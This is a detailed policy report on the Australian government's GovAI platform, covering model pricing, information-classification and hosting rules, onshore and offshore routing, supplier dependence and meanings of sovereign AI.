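| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.10 | 5.50 | 11.55 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.515 | 1.545 | 4.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2369 | 0.3914 | 2.09 |
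| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.0618 | 0.2472 | 0.62 |

Writer's Palmyra X4 would cost US$25 in the United States. Palmyra Vision 7B could not do the job, because each document is twice as long as its maximum input. The Nemotron figures may be too low, because a reasoning model can produce many tokens of working before its answer, and the customer pays for those as output.

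Processing requests in Australia adds little to these prices. Claude 4.5 Sonnet costs 10% more when the customer restricts where AWS may process requests. Gemma 3 12B costs 3% more in Sydney than in the United States.

For a single batch of 1,000 documents, the choice of model hardly affects an agency's budget. Using Gemma saves US$34, roughly what the agency pays for an hour of an official's time. If Gemma's summaries were worse and officials spent two extra hours correcting them, the agency would lose money by using Gemma.

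The case for a small model is much stronger when volume is high and the task is easy. At a million documents a year, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would cost US$34,650 and Gemma 3 12B US$891. Few officials would check that many summaries one by one, so the agency would have to know beforehand that the small model was good enough. It could test this by running 50 documents through both models for less than US$2. To switch between them, the application would mostly just have to name a different model in its requests.

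At these prices, content filtering may cost more than the model. AWS charges US$0.15 per 1,000 blocks of up to 1,000 characters. At about four characters per token, each document and its summary would fill 34 blocks, so filtering the whole batch would cost US$5.10, nearly six times the price of running Gemma. With filtering included, the large model costs less than seven times as much as the small one.

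Older versions can also cost more. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a third less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency that had to wait for GovAI to add the newer version would meanwhile pay more for a weaker model.

An agency doesn't necessarily need one of the newly added developers to get a cheap model. Mistral's smallest model on AWS in Sydney, Ministral 3B, would have produced the 1,000 summaries for US$0.88, a cent less than Gemma 3 12B. The cheapest Claude on AWS at the end of August, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have cost US$11.55, far more than Gemma or Nemotron. By November Anthropic had a much cheaper small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which would cost US$1.05 at Anthropic's own list price.

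## Which information may go to which model, and where it is processed

However cheap a model is, an agency can use it only with information it is allowed to send. Before officials use a GovAI model, they have to check how sensitive their material is, which GovAI service would carry it, and sometimes which country the model runs in. Finance has published most of these rules, but in separate places and not always consistently.

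### The three information levels

Federal officials mark information according to the harm its release could do. GovAI's rules refer to three levels:

| Level | What a leak could cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Minor trouble for routine business | Minutes of a project meeting |
| OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Limited harm to a person, an organisation or the government | A staff member's performance plan |
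| PROTECTED | Damage to the national interest, organisations or individuals | An unpublished budget paper |

The descriptions of harm follow the Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025) and a presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth (2026). In Defence's version, a leak of OFFICIAL: Sensitive information could injure someone but would not endanger their life. The examples come from *Protective markings*, advice for staff at DJSIR, a state department in Victoria. Victoria uses the same labels but reserves PROTECTED for "major damage", so its threshold may be a little higher than the federal one.

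Finance did not design GovAI for SECRET or TOP SECRET, the two levels above PROTECTED. According to a Commonwealth Ombudsman (2026) staff guide, security classifications begin at OFFICIAL: Sensitive, so OFFICIAL is not strictly a security classification. An official who says that a file "isn't classified" may therefore mean that it is OFFICIAL.

The person who creates a document chooses its level. In the Ombudsman's office, staff who receive a document from another agency must keep its marking. If they think the marking is wrong, they must ask that agency to change it and resend the document. So they can't relabel another agency's document to get it into GovAI Chat.

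Privacy law applies separately to personal information at every level. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, personal information is any information or opinion about a person whom a reader could reasonably identify, including facts about their work, even if it is public or wrong. For example, an ordinary OFFICIAL email that names three colleagues contains personal information.

### The frameworks behind the rules

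The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) is the federal government's rulebook for protecting its people, information and resources. The Department of Home Affairs reviews it every year and issued the current version on 1 July 2026 (*PSPF Annual Release*, 2026). The PSPF sets the information levels and requires agencies to authorise a computer system before they use it.

The Information Security Manual (ISM) contains the detailed technical controls, on such things as encryption and access to systems. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes it. Recent editions have added many controls for AI. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reported that the December 2025 edition added requirements for filtering a model's output and monitoring its performance. Since March 2026 the ISM has also required informed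 and explicit consent from the owners of an organisation's data before anyone uses that data to train or improve an AI model.

The Hosting Certification Framework applies to data-centre and cloud providers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview* describes three levels. A provider at the highest level, Strategic, lets the government set conditions on who owns and controls it. An Assured provider faces financial penalties if its ownership or control changes. The penalties are meant to limit the government's cost of moving to another provider. Uncertified providers offer minimal protection, and agencies may use them for non-sensitive data.

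Certified hosting is compulsory for sensitive government data, systems rated PROTECTED and whole-of-government systems, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Safeguarding Australian Government data*. GovAI is a whole-of-government system, so it presumably needs certified hosts even though its chat service accepts nothing above OFFICIAL.

The Department of Home Affairs certifies individual services as well as companies. Its *Hosting Certification steps* puts the average assessment at three to six months, after which each approved service gets its own certification number. An agency should therefore check that the certificate covers the AWS or Microsoft service it plans to use. It is less clear whether a new model that AWS adds to a certified service needs its own assessment. If so, the months of assessment would help explain why GovAI's models are so old, but Home Affairs may well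 treat the model as part of the existing service.

These hosting rules may soon become stricter. *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (Gliddon, 2026) reported that Home Affairs had proposed a standard agreement with stronger security obligations for certified providers and had given them six weeks to comment.

### What an IRAP assessment certifies

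GovAI says that the Model Brokerage service runs on infrastructure that has had an Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) assessment and supports PROTECTED information. An IRAP assessment doesn't certify that agencies may send PROTECTED papers to the models.

An IRAP assessor examines a cloud provider and some of its services against the controls in the ISM, then writes a report. The provider shares the report with agencies considering its services. Each agency uses the report to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2020) calls this "self-authorisation" and says agencies can't transfer their accountability under the PSPF to a provider or anyone else.

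People in the industry talk about IRAP as if software could pass or fail it. Gliddon and Pollock wrote that Finance wanted suppliers to offer chat software that could "pass IRAP certification to PROTECTED". This probably means that an assessor checks the software against the controls for PROTECTED systems and finds nothing that would stop an agency from authorising it.

An IRAP assessment of Amazon Bedrock would not cover the grants system that an agency connects to it. Agencies must hire IRAP assessors for their own cloud systems too, according to a second page from the Australian Signals Directorate (2020). The assessments cover only security, so a model running on well-protected computers could still invent a reason for refusing a grant.

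The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cloud assessment and authorisation FAQ* (2025) recommends a new assessment at least every 24 months, though an older report does not automatically become invalid. Between assessments, providers are supposed to add notes about important changes. A service that gains new models every few weeks can change a lot in two years, so an agency should probably read the notes as carefully as the report.

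Moving up to PROTECTED is a large step, partly because of the rules for the provider's staff. At OFFICIAL: Sensitive, staff don't need Australian security clearances, although the provider should screen them before they are hired. At PROTECTED, anyone who can reach the equipment, in person or over a network, generally needs a clearance, though the Australian Signals Directorate allows temporary exceptions under supervision. Keeping the server in Australia is therefore not enough by itself, because a global cloud company may have engineers in several countries who could in theory log in to it.

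### Storage, processing and reuse

An agency needs to know where a service stores data, where inference runs, and whether the model's supplier keeps the data or trains on it. Where a model runs doesn't determine what the supplier keeps. For example, a supplier could run a model in Melbourne and still keep a copy of each request.

Finance says GovAI Chat stores users' past conversations in Australia. By default, the Model Brokerage service doesn't keep the text of requests.

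GovAI says of its brokerage that data is "Not retained, not used for training". Of GovAI Chat, it says only that AI model providers don't keep what users enter "for training purposes". That wording would allow a provider to keep it for another reason, and AI companies often store requests for a few weeks to look for misuse. GovAI may just have worded the two pages differently, but a security officer assessing GovAI Chat would be wise to ask whether providers keep data for other reasons. GovAI offers its security documents to agencies that need them for a risk assessment.

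### The rule for each service

Each part of GovAI that runs models has its own limits on information:

| Service | Highest level allowed | Where inference runs |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Chat (trial) | OFFICIAL | Only in Australia |
| Model Brokerage service | No limit published | In Australia by default, overseas as an exception |
| GovAI Hosting, sandbox | Public or synthetic data only | Finance describes the platform as Australian-based |
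| GovAI Hosting, test environment | OFFICIAL: Sensitive, if the agency authorises it | As above, but its IRAP assessment was still under way in 2026 |
| Interactive Learning Environment | Public or synthetic data only | Not published |

The most important gap in the table is the limit for the brokerage. GovAI states a limit for every other service, but for the brokerage it describes only the infrastructure, perhaps because each agency has to authorise its own application and set a limit for it.

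The onshore rule applies to every model in GovAI Chat. GovAI says the second stage of the trial, which began on 27 July 2026, came with "new models". It doesn't name them, but the timing suggests that they include at least some of the Google, Nvidia and Writer models that iTnews reported that month.

### Onshore routing and its exception

Official accounts of the brokerage give different impressions of whether requests can leave Australia. Two of them suggest that requests always stay in the country. The OECD entry on GovAI's technical services describes the brokerage as "enforcing onshore routing", and the Department of Finance wrote in its May brief that the brokerage gives agencies access to "onshore AI models", and mentioned no others.

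But GovAI's own page about the brokerage includes the phrase "Models On-shore, global inference available". Finance then told iTnews in July that agencies may request offshore models "only where risk assessments have been completed and controls applied", and subject to "classification limits".

These accounts are consistent if the gateway blocks every offshore model until an agency has permission to use it. Routing would then be onshore for most agencies, and the OECD entry would have left out the exception. The statement to iTnews is the most detailed of the four and later than the May brief, so it is the best guide to the current rule. An agency that needs a guarantee of onshore processing should get it in writing for each model.

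Finance did not tell iTnews what the classification limits are. OFFICIAL is a reasonable guess for offshore models, since federal policy already lets public servants put OFFICIAL information into public AI tools, some of which may process it overseas. To send anything higher offshore, an agency would have to argue against the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation to use cloud services located in Australia for classified data.

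### GovAI Chat and PROTECTED information

Finance designed GovAI Chat to handle PROTECTED information. The OECD's database entry on GovAI Chat says it meets the PSPF's standards, "enabling safe handling of sensitive and PROTECTED-level information". GovAI's page on the service also lists this as a feature, but notes that it will come in a later release.

The date for supporting PROTECTED information has slipped at least once. In May 2026 the Department of Finance wrote that work on PROTECTED information had begun and that it expected to complete accreditation between July and September 2026. By 17 July, Gliddon and Pollock were reporting that the app would support PROTECTED data "from late 2026".

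On 30 November 2026, GovAI's page on the trial still allowed only public and OFFICIAL information. Finance does not appear to have announced the accreditation by early December. Finance may not have switched the feature on yet, even if the security work is finished, or the page may be out of date. Users have to follow the rule on the page until GovAI changes it. The OFFICIAL limit also excludes OFFICIAL: Sensitive information, the next level up, which covers much ordinary work on staff, clients and contracts.

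GovAI Chat's limit on what information staff can enter will matter to an agency that mostly handles legal advice, but one that mostly writes routine correspondence may hardly notice it. The Attorney-General's Department found that staff soon lost interest in AI tools that could take only public information. In iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*, Antony Spence, who runs the department's IT support, recalled their reaction as "I've got actual work to do, and I can't use my data". The department has since set up Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about a set of documents, for information up to PROTECTED. GovAI Chat is less restrictive than the public-only tools because it also accepts OFFICIAL information.

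Finance, which runs GovAI, also has to use a different product for its own PROTECTED work for now. Its staff can use Microsoft 365 Copilot inside the department's network with information up to PROTECTED, according to the Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* adds that this applies only to the full Copilot licence in "work mode", and only for a use that staff have registered.

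### Who approves a model

Home Affairs decides which suppliers agencies may use without extra checks, Finance decides what GovAI offers, and each agency decides whether its own use is acceptable, so no single body approves an AI model for every government use.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* of October 2025 covers generative AI and OFFICIAL information. An agency doesn't need to do its own check for foreign ownership, control or influence if a certified provider hosts the AI product, or if the product comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Home Affairs had already done security assessments of those two companies, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*. For other providers, the agency must do the check itself.

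The advisory lists 16 certified providers, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, but not Nvidia, Writer or Mistral. If AWS hosts Nemotron for GovAI, the exemption for hosted products seems to apply. But the advisory also says that "All other providers must be assessed", without making clear whether a company that built a model but doesn't run it counts as a provider. Finance presumably settled this before adding the models, but it has not published its reasoning.

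A model joins the platform when Finance approves it. For GovAI Chat, a delegate of Finance's chief information security officer must also authorise each trial. Finance hasn't published its criteria for choosing models, and the OECD entry on GovAI Chat mentions only "a focus on security and sovereignty".

### Who answers for its use

Once an agency starts to use a model, it bears most of the responsibility. Finance told iTnews that agencies "are responsible for their use of any models" from the brokerage and must put suitable safeguards in place. They have to assess the risks, filter content and follow privacy law. Responsibility for GovAI Chat is shared more evenly, with Finance responsible for the platform and its security and each agency for whether its staff follow the rules.

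If an agency's software sent OFFICIAL: Sensitive files to an offshore model that the agency could use only for public documents, the agency would be at fault, even though the gateway had accepted the request. If a flaw in the gateway exposed the files, Finance would have to answer for the gateway, but the agency would still have to explain why it had judged the service safe enough, because the PSPF doesn't let it pass on its accountability.

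Several officials have similar titles, which can make it hard to tell who is responsible within an agency:

- The accountable official for the brokerage is a senior executive who signs the agreement with Finance.
- The AI accountable official oversees the governance and assurance of AI across the agency.
- The chief AI officer promotes the use of AI.
- The accountable authority, usually the head of the agency, must carry out security directions from Home Affairs.

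One person may hold more than one of these roles. GovAI requires the senior executive's signature to join the brokerage, but doesn't specify whether the same person must approve a later request for an offshore model. It would make sense for an agency to decide this itself and record its decision, especially if the executive signed when only onshore models were available.

The AI Review Committee advises on high-risk uses of AI but doesn't approve models. In May the Department of Finance described this advice as "non-binding" and expected the committee to meet for the first time in late June 2026. The committee will probably see few uses of the brokerage, because GovAI accepts only low-risk uses there. Under the current rules, an agency with a high-risk use would have to run the system somewhere else, even if the committee's advice was favourable.

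### The ban on DeepSeek

Home Affairs can also exclude a supplier altogether. On 4 February 2025 it directed agencies to block the products, applications and web services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and to remove any they found on government systems and devices. The head of Home Affairs can issue such an order after considering advice from the government's technical security agencies, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The orders bind non-corporate Commonwealth entities, according to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*. These are the same bodies that may use the brokerage.

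An offshore model needs a favourable risk assessment, but an agency's assessment wouldn't be enough for DeepSeek, which is banned from Australian government devices. MLex's *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices, amid security concerns* (2025) reported that public servants could apply for an exemption for "legitimate business".

Open-weight models make the ban harder to interpret, because a request to one of the copies that AWS runs in Sydney doesn't have to reach DeepSeek. In its summary of the direction, Home Affairs refers to "DeepSeek products" but doesn't say whether they include the copies that AWS runs. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* is clearer, as it covers anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which seems to include AWS's copies. Finance has avoided the problem, at least in public, because none of its lists of GovAI models includes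 DeepSeek.

The 2025 direction names only DeepSeek, not the other Chinese developers whose models AWS runs in Sydney. In October 2025 Home Affairs issued a broader direction that requires agencies to follow the Commonwealth Technology Standard. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* reported that the standard includes a "Deny List" of products that agencies must remove. Home Affairs can presumably add AI products to the list without writing a new direction for each company.

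### Four cases

For example, an official may use GovAI Chat to write a one-page summary of an OFFICIAL brief on road safety if their agency has joined the trial and they use a government-managed device. They can choose any model in the menu, since all of them run in Australia.

In most agencies the official could also paste the brief into the public version of ChatGPT or Claude. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* permits this for OFFICIAL information, subject to the agency's own policy. GovAI Chat doesn't allow more sensitive material than the public tools do, but it keeps the brief in Australia, gives the government control of the record of the conversation, and doesn't require the official to have a personal account with an AI company.

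The published rules are less helpful if the brief names people who died in crashes or discusses their families. Finance restricted the use of personal information in the first stage of the trial. GovAI's page on the second stage doesn't mention it, so the official would have to ask the agency's privacy team.

A welfare agency wants its case-management system to summarise a client's notes, which are marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive, before each interview. Officials are not allowed to paste these notes into GovAI Chat. The agency's software may be able to send them to a model through the brokerage gateway, even if both routes use the same model in the same data centre.

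The case for allowing it is fairly strong. The infrastructure supports a higher level than these notes need, and using an onshore model avoids the question of offshore limits. The agency would have to show that the use is low-risk, which is plausible if a trained officer reads the full notes before making any decision. It would also have to comply with privacy law and get its own system assessed and authorised.

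But GovAI has not published a statement that agencies may send OFFICIAL: Sensitive information through the brokerage, and Home Affairs' advice on generative AI covers only OFFICIAL information. The agency should get Finance's written agreement for the particular model before it sends any real notes. Until then, it could test the software on invented notes.

At least one agency seems to have been cautious. The Department of Veterans' Affairs planned to trial a GovAI-based tool that reads claims documents, without using veterans' personal data, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, a page of AI-generated summaries of changes to the department's public statement on AI. The department's reasons aren't clear, and the page doesn't specify whether the tool uses the brokerage or Hosting.

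**Public documents sent to a newer offshore model.** A regulator wants to use GPT-6 Astra, which Australian AWS customers can access only through global routing, to compare 500 published submissions. Leaking the submissions would do no harm because anyone can already read them. The regulator must still complete a risk assessment, apply controls and request access.

This can be justified even for public documents, because the instructions sent with them may not be public. For example, a request to find the weakest arguments against a proposed fee would reveal that the regulator was preparing to defend the fee. Software can also send the wrong file, and a connection approved for public documents would not block a confidential one. The regulator could reduce that risk by giving the software access only to a folder of published material.

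Finance's statement that agencies "may request" offshore models implies that Finance makes the final decision, but it doesn't name the person who decides or say how long this takes. It also isn't clear how to assess a model's location when each query could be processed in a different country. Finance could treat the whole world as one destination, or insist on a model that runs in a single known country. There is also no public list of offshore models to show whether GPT-6 Astra is available.

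If the regulator doesn't need a newer model, it can avoid the process by using an onshore one. An official could also upload some of the submissions to GovAI Chat, which accepts public documents, but uploading all 500 by hand would be slow.

A policy officer wants to check an unpublished budget paper, classified PROTECTED, for contradictions. The officer can't put it into GovAI Chat, the training app or either of the Hosting environments. Removing the title and the minister's name wouldn't help, because the sensitive figures would still be there.

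Only the brokerage is in doubt. GovAI says its infrastructure supports PROTECTED, but this doesn't establish that the officer's own software, the model's host and the host's staff all meet the requirements for that level. Without specific approval from both Finance and the agency, the officer should assume that PROTECTED information may not be sent through the brokerage. Sending it to an offshore model would be even harder to justify.

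The officer may be able to use an AI tool outside GovAI. At the Attorney-General's Department, officers can put a PROTECTED paper into the approved versions of Copilot Chat and NotebookLM, and at Finance they can put one into the full version of Microsoft 365 Copilot for a registered use. An officer whose agency has no such tool will have to check the paper without AI, at least until GovAI Chat accepts PROTECTED information.

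## Does a wider choice of models reduce dependence on suppliers?

The federal government thinks it does. In its chapter of the APS AI Plan, the Digital Transformation Agency lists "preventing vendor lock-in" among GovAI's purposes. Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because changing to another would cost too much. Later in the chapter, the agency makes the more modest claim that tools from several providers reduce the risk of lock-in and of ending up with obsolete technology.

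Agencies that reach every model through one gateway can send their requests to OpenAI or Mistral if Anthropic doubles its prices. This gives Anthropic a reason not to double them.

A wider choice of models reduces dependence on suppliers only if agencies can change models cheaply, the other models are good enough, and the suppliers don't all fail at the same time. Changing models is fairly cheap for simple software, and most office work can be done with a decent alternative model. The argument is much weaker on the third condition, because most of GovAI's models probably reach agencies through one American company.

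### The cost of changing models

An agency's software specifies a model in each request, so a programmer could replace Claude with Gemma in a few minutes. With the gateway, the agency also doesn't need to sign a new contract. But it does have to test whether its software still works with the new model.

Instructions written for one model often work less well with another. Claude might keep to a 200-word limit that a smaller model ignores. Another model might add a friendly opening sentence to what should be a plain table, and the agency's software might then fail to read it.

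Most of the cost of testing is staff time. Suppose an agency tests a new model on 300 old documents, and an official spends five minutes checking each summary. The official finds problems, a programmer rewrites the instructions, and the official checks a second batch of summaries. At about US$34 an hour for the official:

300 summaries × 5 minutes = 25 hours

25 hours × US$34 × 2 rounds = US$1,700

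Producing 300 summaries with Claude 4.5 Sonnet costs only about US$10. Switching from that model to Gemma 3 12B saves about US$34 per 1,000 documents, so the agency would recover its US$1,700 after about 50,000 documents. That would take under three weeks for an agency with a million documents a year, but ten years for one with 5,000, and AWS will have retired both models long before then. These figures exclude the programmer's time and any new privacy or security assessment.

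Some applications are harder to move from one model to another. A search tool built on an embedding model stores a list of numbers for every passage. A different embedding model would produce numbers that can't be compared with the old ones, so the agency would have to process its whole collection again. Agents are also hard to move, because a model that writes good letters may still choose the wrong program partway through a task.

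Finance is looking for products that could help with agents. According to Gliddon and Pollock, it asked suppliers in July 2026 about gateways for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. An agency that connects its records system through this standard can keep the connection when it changes models.

GovAI's discounts for committed use may increase an agency's dependence on a supplier. If the commitment is to a particular model, an agency that switches models early could pay for two at once. GovAI's public description doesn't specify what the commitment covers, so an agency would need to check before committing.

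But agencies have to do much of this testing anyway whenever AWS retires a model they use. Testing a Mistral model alongside a newer Claude model would add relatively little work, especially if the agency has kept its test documents and a record of what a good answer looks like.

### Whether the alternatives are good enough

If Claude were removed from GovAI, an official who uses it to tidy emails could switch to GPT-4o or a Mistral model and might barely notice the difference. Transcription also has two suppliers, OpenAI (Whisper) and Mistral (Voxtral). An agency that uses Claude to find contradictions across a 300-page contract would find it harder to switch.

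The July additions help most with easy work. GovAI's Gemma is probably the older and much weaker Gemma 3. It may sort letters by topic well, but it isn't a substitute for a leading model on a difficult task. If GovAI's Palmyra is the small image reader, it can't replace any of the general models.

A weaker model can still reduce dependence if an agency divides its work between models. It could send a million routine summaries to Gemma and keep Claude for a few thousand hard cases. A rise in Claude's price would then affect only a small part of its bill. But the agency would still depend just as much on Claude for the hard cases, which may be the ones that matter most. A published comparison of GovAI's models on real government work would help agencies decide which tasks to give each model.

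### Who supplies each layer

An official who uses a model to get an answer also depends on whoever supplies the chips, the data centre, the software around the model and the login.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Home country | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Probably Nvidia and Amazon, with most manufacturing by TSMC | United States; Taiwan for TSMC | None known |
| Cloud | Microsoft and Amazon | United States | None known |
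| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, joined by Google, Nvidia and Writer | United States, except Mistral (France) | Three more developers, all American |
| Gateway | Finance | Australia | None known |
| Chat application | Finance, using Azure and AWS | Australia, on American clouds | Finance asked suppliers about a possible replacement |
| Login | GovTEAMS, which runs on Microsoft Azure and Office 365 | Australia, on an American cloud | Finance planned to add a government sign-on service |

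The additions therefore diversified only one layer, by company but not by country. On iTnews's list, two of the three developers were American before July, and five of six were afterwards. GovAI's own pages also list Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere and the British company Stability AI. With those included, the American share still rose, from half to two thirds.

The cloud providers probably matter more than the number of model developers. GovAI gets GPT through Microsoft and Claude through AWS. The Mistral, Google, Nvidia and Writer models probably come through AWS too, since AWS has offered all four in Sydney. If so, a failure at AWS could cut off models from five of the six developers at once.

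Suppose each developer's model is unavailable on one day in 100 for reasons of its own. Two unrelated models would both be down on one day in 10,000. If both also ran on a cloud that fails on one day in 500, they would both be down on slightly more than one day in 500, about 20 times as often. Adding more models on the same cloud would barely lower that figure, but adding one on a different cloud would lower it substantially.

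GovAI uses two clouds, so software that uses GPT-4o through Azure could keep working during an AWS outage. AWS also has data centres in both Sydney and Melbourne, so a fire or power failure in one city would not necessarily stop everything.

Chat users may be less well protected if the outage is at Microsoft. When the trial began, they signed in through GovTEAMS, which according to GovAI runs on Microsoft's cloud. A serious Microsoft failure could therefore lock officials out of Claude even while it was running normally on AWS. Finance planned to let second-stage users sign in with their own agency's account through VANguard, the government's single sign-on service. They would then no longer need GovTEAMS to sign in, though many agency accounts probably depend on Microsoft too.

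Amazon has no reason to oppose a wide choice of models, because it sells them all. A customer can switch models on Amazon's cloud and still pay Amazon. In a post about the models on its cloud for the US government, AWS tells American agencies that model choice is how they "stay in control of their own innovation". Some of the developers also have financial ties to the cloud companies. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI.

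In *Policymakers need sovereign AI, not commercial gadgets*, Ciriello, Thow and Chen (2026) made a similar complaint about the wider government. They pointed to its Microsoft contracts, its heavy use of AWS, and an AWS outage that disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals in several countries. The three University of Sydney researchers are not neutral, because they have built a public-interest AI tool of their own, but the overlap they describe is easy to see in GovAI.

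Agencies also depend on the gateway. If Finance's gateway stopped working, every application that uses it would lose access to all the models, however many there were. An agency with an urgent service might want a direct contract with one supplier as a backup.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

A month before the GovAI additions, the United States government showed how a whole country's suppliers could become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, its Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). *EthicAI launches Selma as Australian firms seek AI control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the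 suspension applied to customers worldwide.

GovAI's applications were probably unaffected, because the only Claude models on Finance's June list were Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were well behind Anthropic's best. Some agencies also use Claude outside GovAI, and it is unclear whether any of them lost a model they relied on. Lagonsin's article links the episode to growing interest in locally controlled AI among Australian agencies, but the article is about a product launch by a Sydney consultancy that gains from that interest.

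If the order had covered Claude 4.5 Sonnet, running the model in Sydney would not have helped, because Anthropic and AWS are American companies and have to obey American orders wherever their computers are. But the gateway would have let an agency move to GPT-4o or Mistral Large 3 within days, perhaps with a few weeks of poorer results while the agency fixed its instructions.

If Washington's June order had restricted all advanced American models, GovAI would have kept only one of the six developers on iTnews' list, Mistral. If it had also restricted American cloud services, GovAI would probably have lost Mistral's models too, since they appear to run on AWS. Such restrictions would be extreme between close allies, and nothing in the June order suggests that it was aimed at Australia. Still, OpenAI was affected that summer as well as Anthropic, limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the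 US government's request, according to the same Lawfare article.

GovAI added the models within weeks of the withdrawal, but probably not because of it. AWS had been running Gemma and Nemotron in Sydney since February, and Finance had wanted to add models since at least 2025. Finance would also have been unlikely to respond to an American export order by adding three more American suppliers.

### Four meanings of "sovereign AI"

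People who want Australia to avoid this kind of dependence often call for sovereign AI, but they don't all want the same thing. The term can mean anything from national self-reliance to cultural preservation, according to the Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*. The institute, an Australian think tank, rates a country on 103 separate capabilities and objects to treating AI as either sovereign or not. In 2024, a Senate inquiry into Australian technology firms also heard evidence about "contested definitions of sovereignty", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues and committee view*.

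Four meanings are relevant to GovAI:

- **Location.** The model runs and stores data in Australia.
- **Legal control.** Only Australian law and Australian courts can decide who sees the data or whether the service continues.
- **Possession of the weights.** The government has its own copy of the model and can run it.
- **Local development.** An Australian organisation built the model.

Claude running in an AWS data centre in Sydney meets the first test but none of the others. A copy of Gemma on computers owned by an Australian company would meet the first and third tests and most of the second, although Google built it. A model that an Australian company built but ran on AWS in Oregon would fail the location test despite being locally developed, and American authorities could reach its data more easily than GovAI's.

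When the government discusses sovereignty in relation to GovAI, it mostly means location. In the APS AI Plan, the Digital Transformation Agency argued that more onshore models would strengthen "data sovereignty". Ciriello and colleagues reject this definition as too narrow. They want public oversight of the infrastructure, the algorithms and the interfaces officials use, and they argue that citizens can't control how a commercial model is trained or how commercial pressure may change it.

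### How American law applies to data in Australia

American authorities can sometimes make a US company hand over data stored in another country. The main law is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. An American court could therefore order AWS or Microsoft to produce a file from a data centre in Sydney if the company could access it.

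Investigators generally need a warrant to read the content of someone's messages, and a judge must first find probable cause that the messages will contain evidence of a crime. Intelligence agencies have had broader powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed them to make American companies help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a judge approving each target.

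Australia has some legal protection under its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, in force since January 2024. The agreement lets each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies in cases of serious crime, but American investigators may not use it to target Australian government bodies or people in Australia. They could still try to get an ordinary American warrant, which the company could then ask the court to cancel or narrow.

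The best technical safeguard is not to store the data. The Model Brokerage service keeps no text by default, so if the model's host doesn't either, the text of a grants letter couldn't be recovered under a warrant a month later. GovAI Chat is more exposed because it saves conversations. Finance could encrypt them with keys that the cloud company doesn't have, so that no one else could read the stored copies. But a model normally has to work on readable text, so encryption wouldn't protect a conversation while the model was answering.

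An interruption to the service seems more likely than an American warrant for an Australian department's files, since Anthropic's customers have already had an interruption and a warrant would be an extraordinary step against an ally. The safeguards against a warrant would not prevent an interruption.

### When open weights protect supply

Gemma and Nemotron are open-weight models, so if Google stopped offering Gemma, an agency with its own copy could keep using it. An agency that uses Gemma through AWS has no copy of its own. Like a customer of Claude, it can lose access, because AWS can stop running the model whenever its contracts allow.

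This seems to have happened to Writer's image reader, which AWS stopped listing in Australia between July and November 2026. Open weights would have helped Finance only if it had saved a copy and had somewhere else to run it.

Gemma 4's licence would make it a safer model to keep in reserve than Gemma 3. Gemma 4 has a standard Apache licence, which is irrevocable, so Google can't cancel it for a user who keeps to its terms. Google's older terms, which cover Gemma 3, let the company restrict uses that it reasonably believes break them, though a government department is unlikely to face such a restriction.

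An emergency copy would need enough processors to serve everyone who depended on it. For illustration, suppose 200,000 public servants each asked for five answers of 500 tokens in an eight-hour day:

200,000 × 5 × 500 = 500 million tokens a day, or about 17,000 a second

Peak demand might be three times as high, or about 52,000 tokens a second. If each processor could generate 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, the government would need about 52 processors. That is a small cluster by AI industry standards, but long documents, bigger models and spare machines could easily make the number several times higher.

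The government would also need engineers, security approval and regular practice in switching models. Without that practice, an agency might discover only during an outage that the backup model can't read its files.

Finance wouldn't have to build a data centre for this. Two Australian companies, Macquarie Telecom and Vault Cloud, are among the providers Home Affairs has certified, according to iTnews, and either might be able to host the processors. The chips would probably still come from Nvidia, so Australia would depend on an American company to expand. But chips already in Canberra would keep working if the United States stopped selling new ones, whereas a cloud service can be cut off the same day.

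Gliddon and Pollock reported that Finance asked suppliers in July about platforms for managing open-source models. Running an open-source model on Australian-owned computers would probably reduce the government's dependence on suppliers more than adding the three model families did.

### The supplier agreements

While Finance was adding models, the government was also building closer ties with two existing suppliers. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and another with Microsoft on 23 April. The Department of Finance says both include provisions that support the APS AI Plan. The day after the Anthropic signing, the Canberra Times ran a story headlined "Tech giant eyes wider APS rollout under new agreement", which Finance includes in its list of press coverage.

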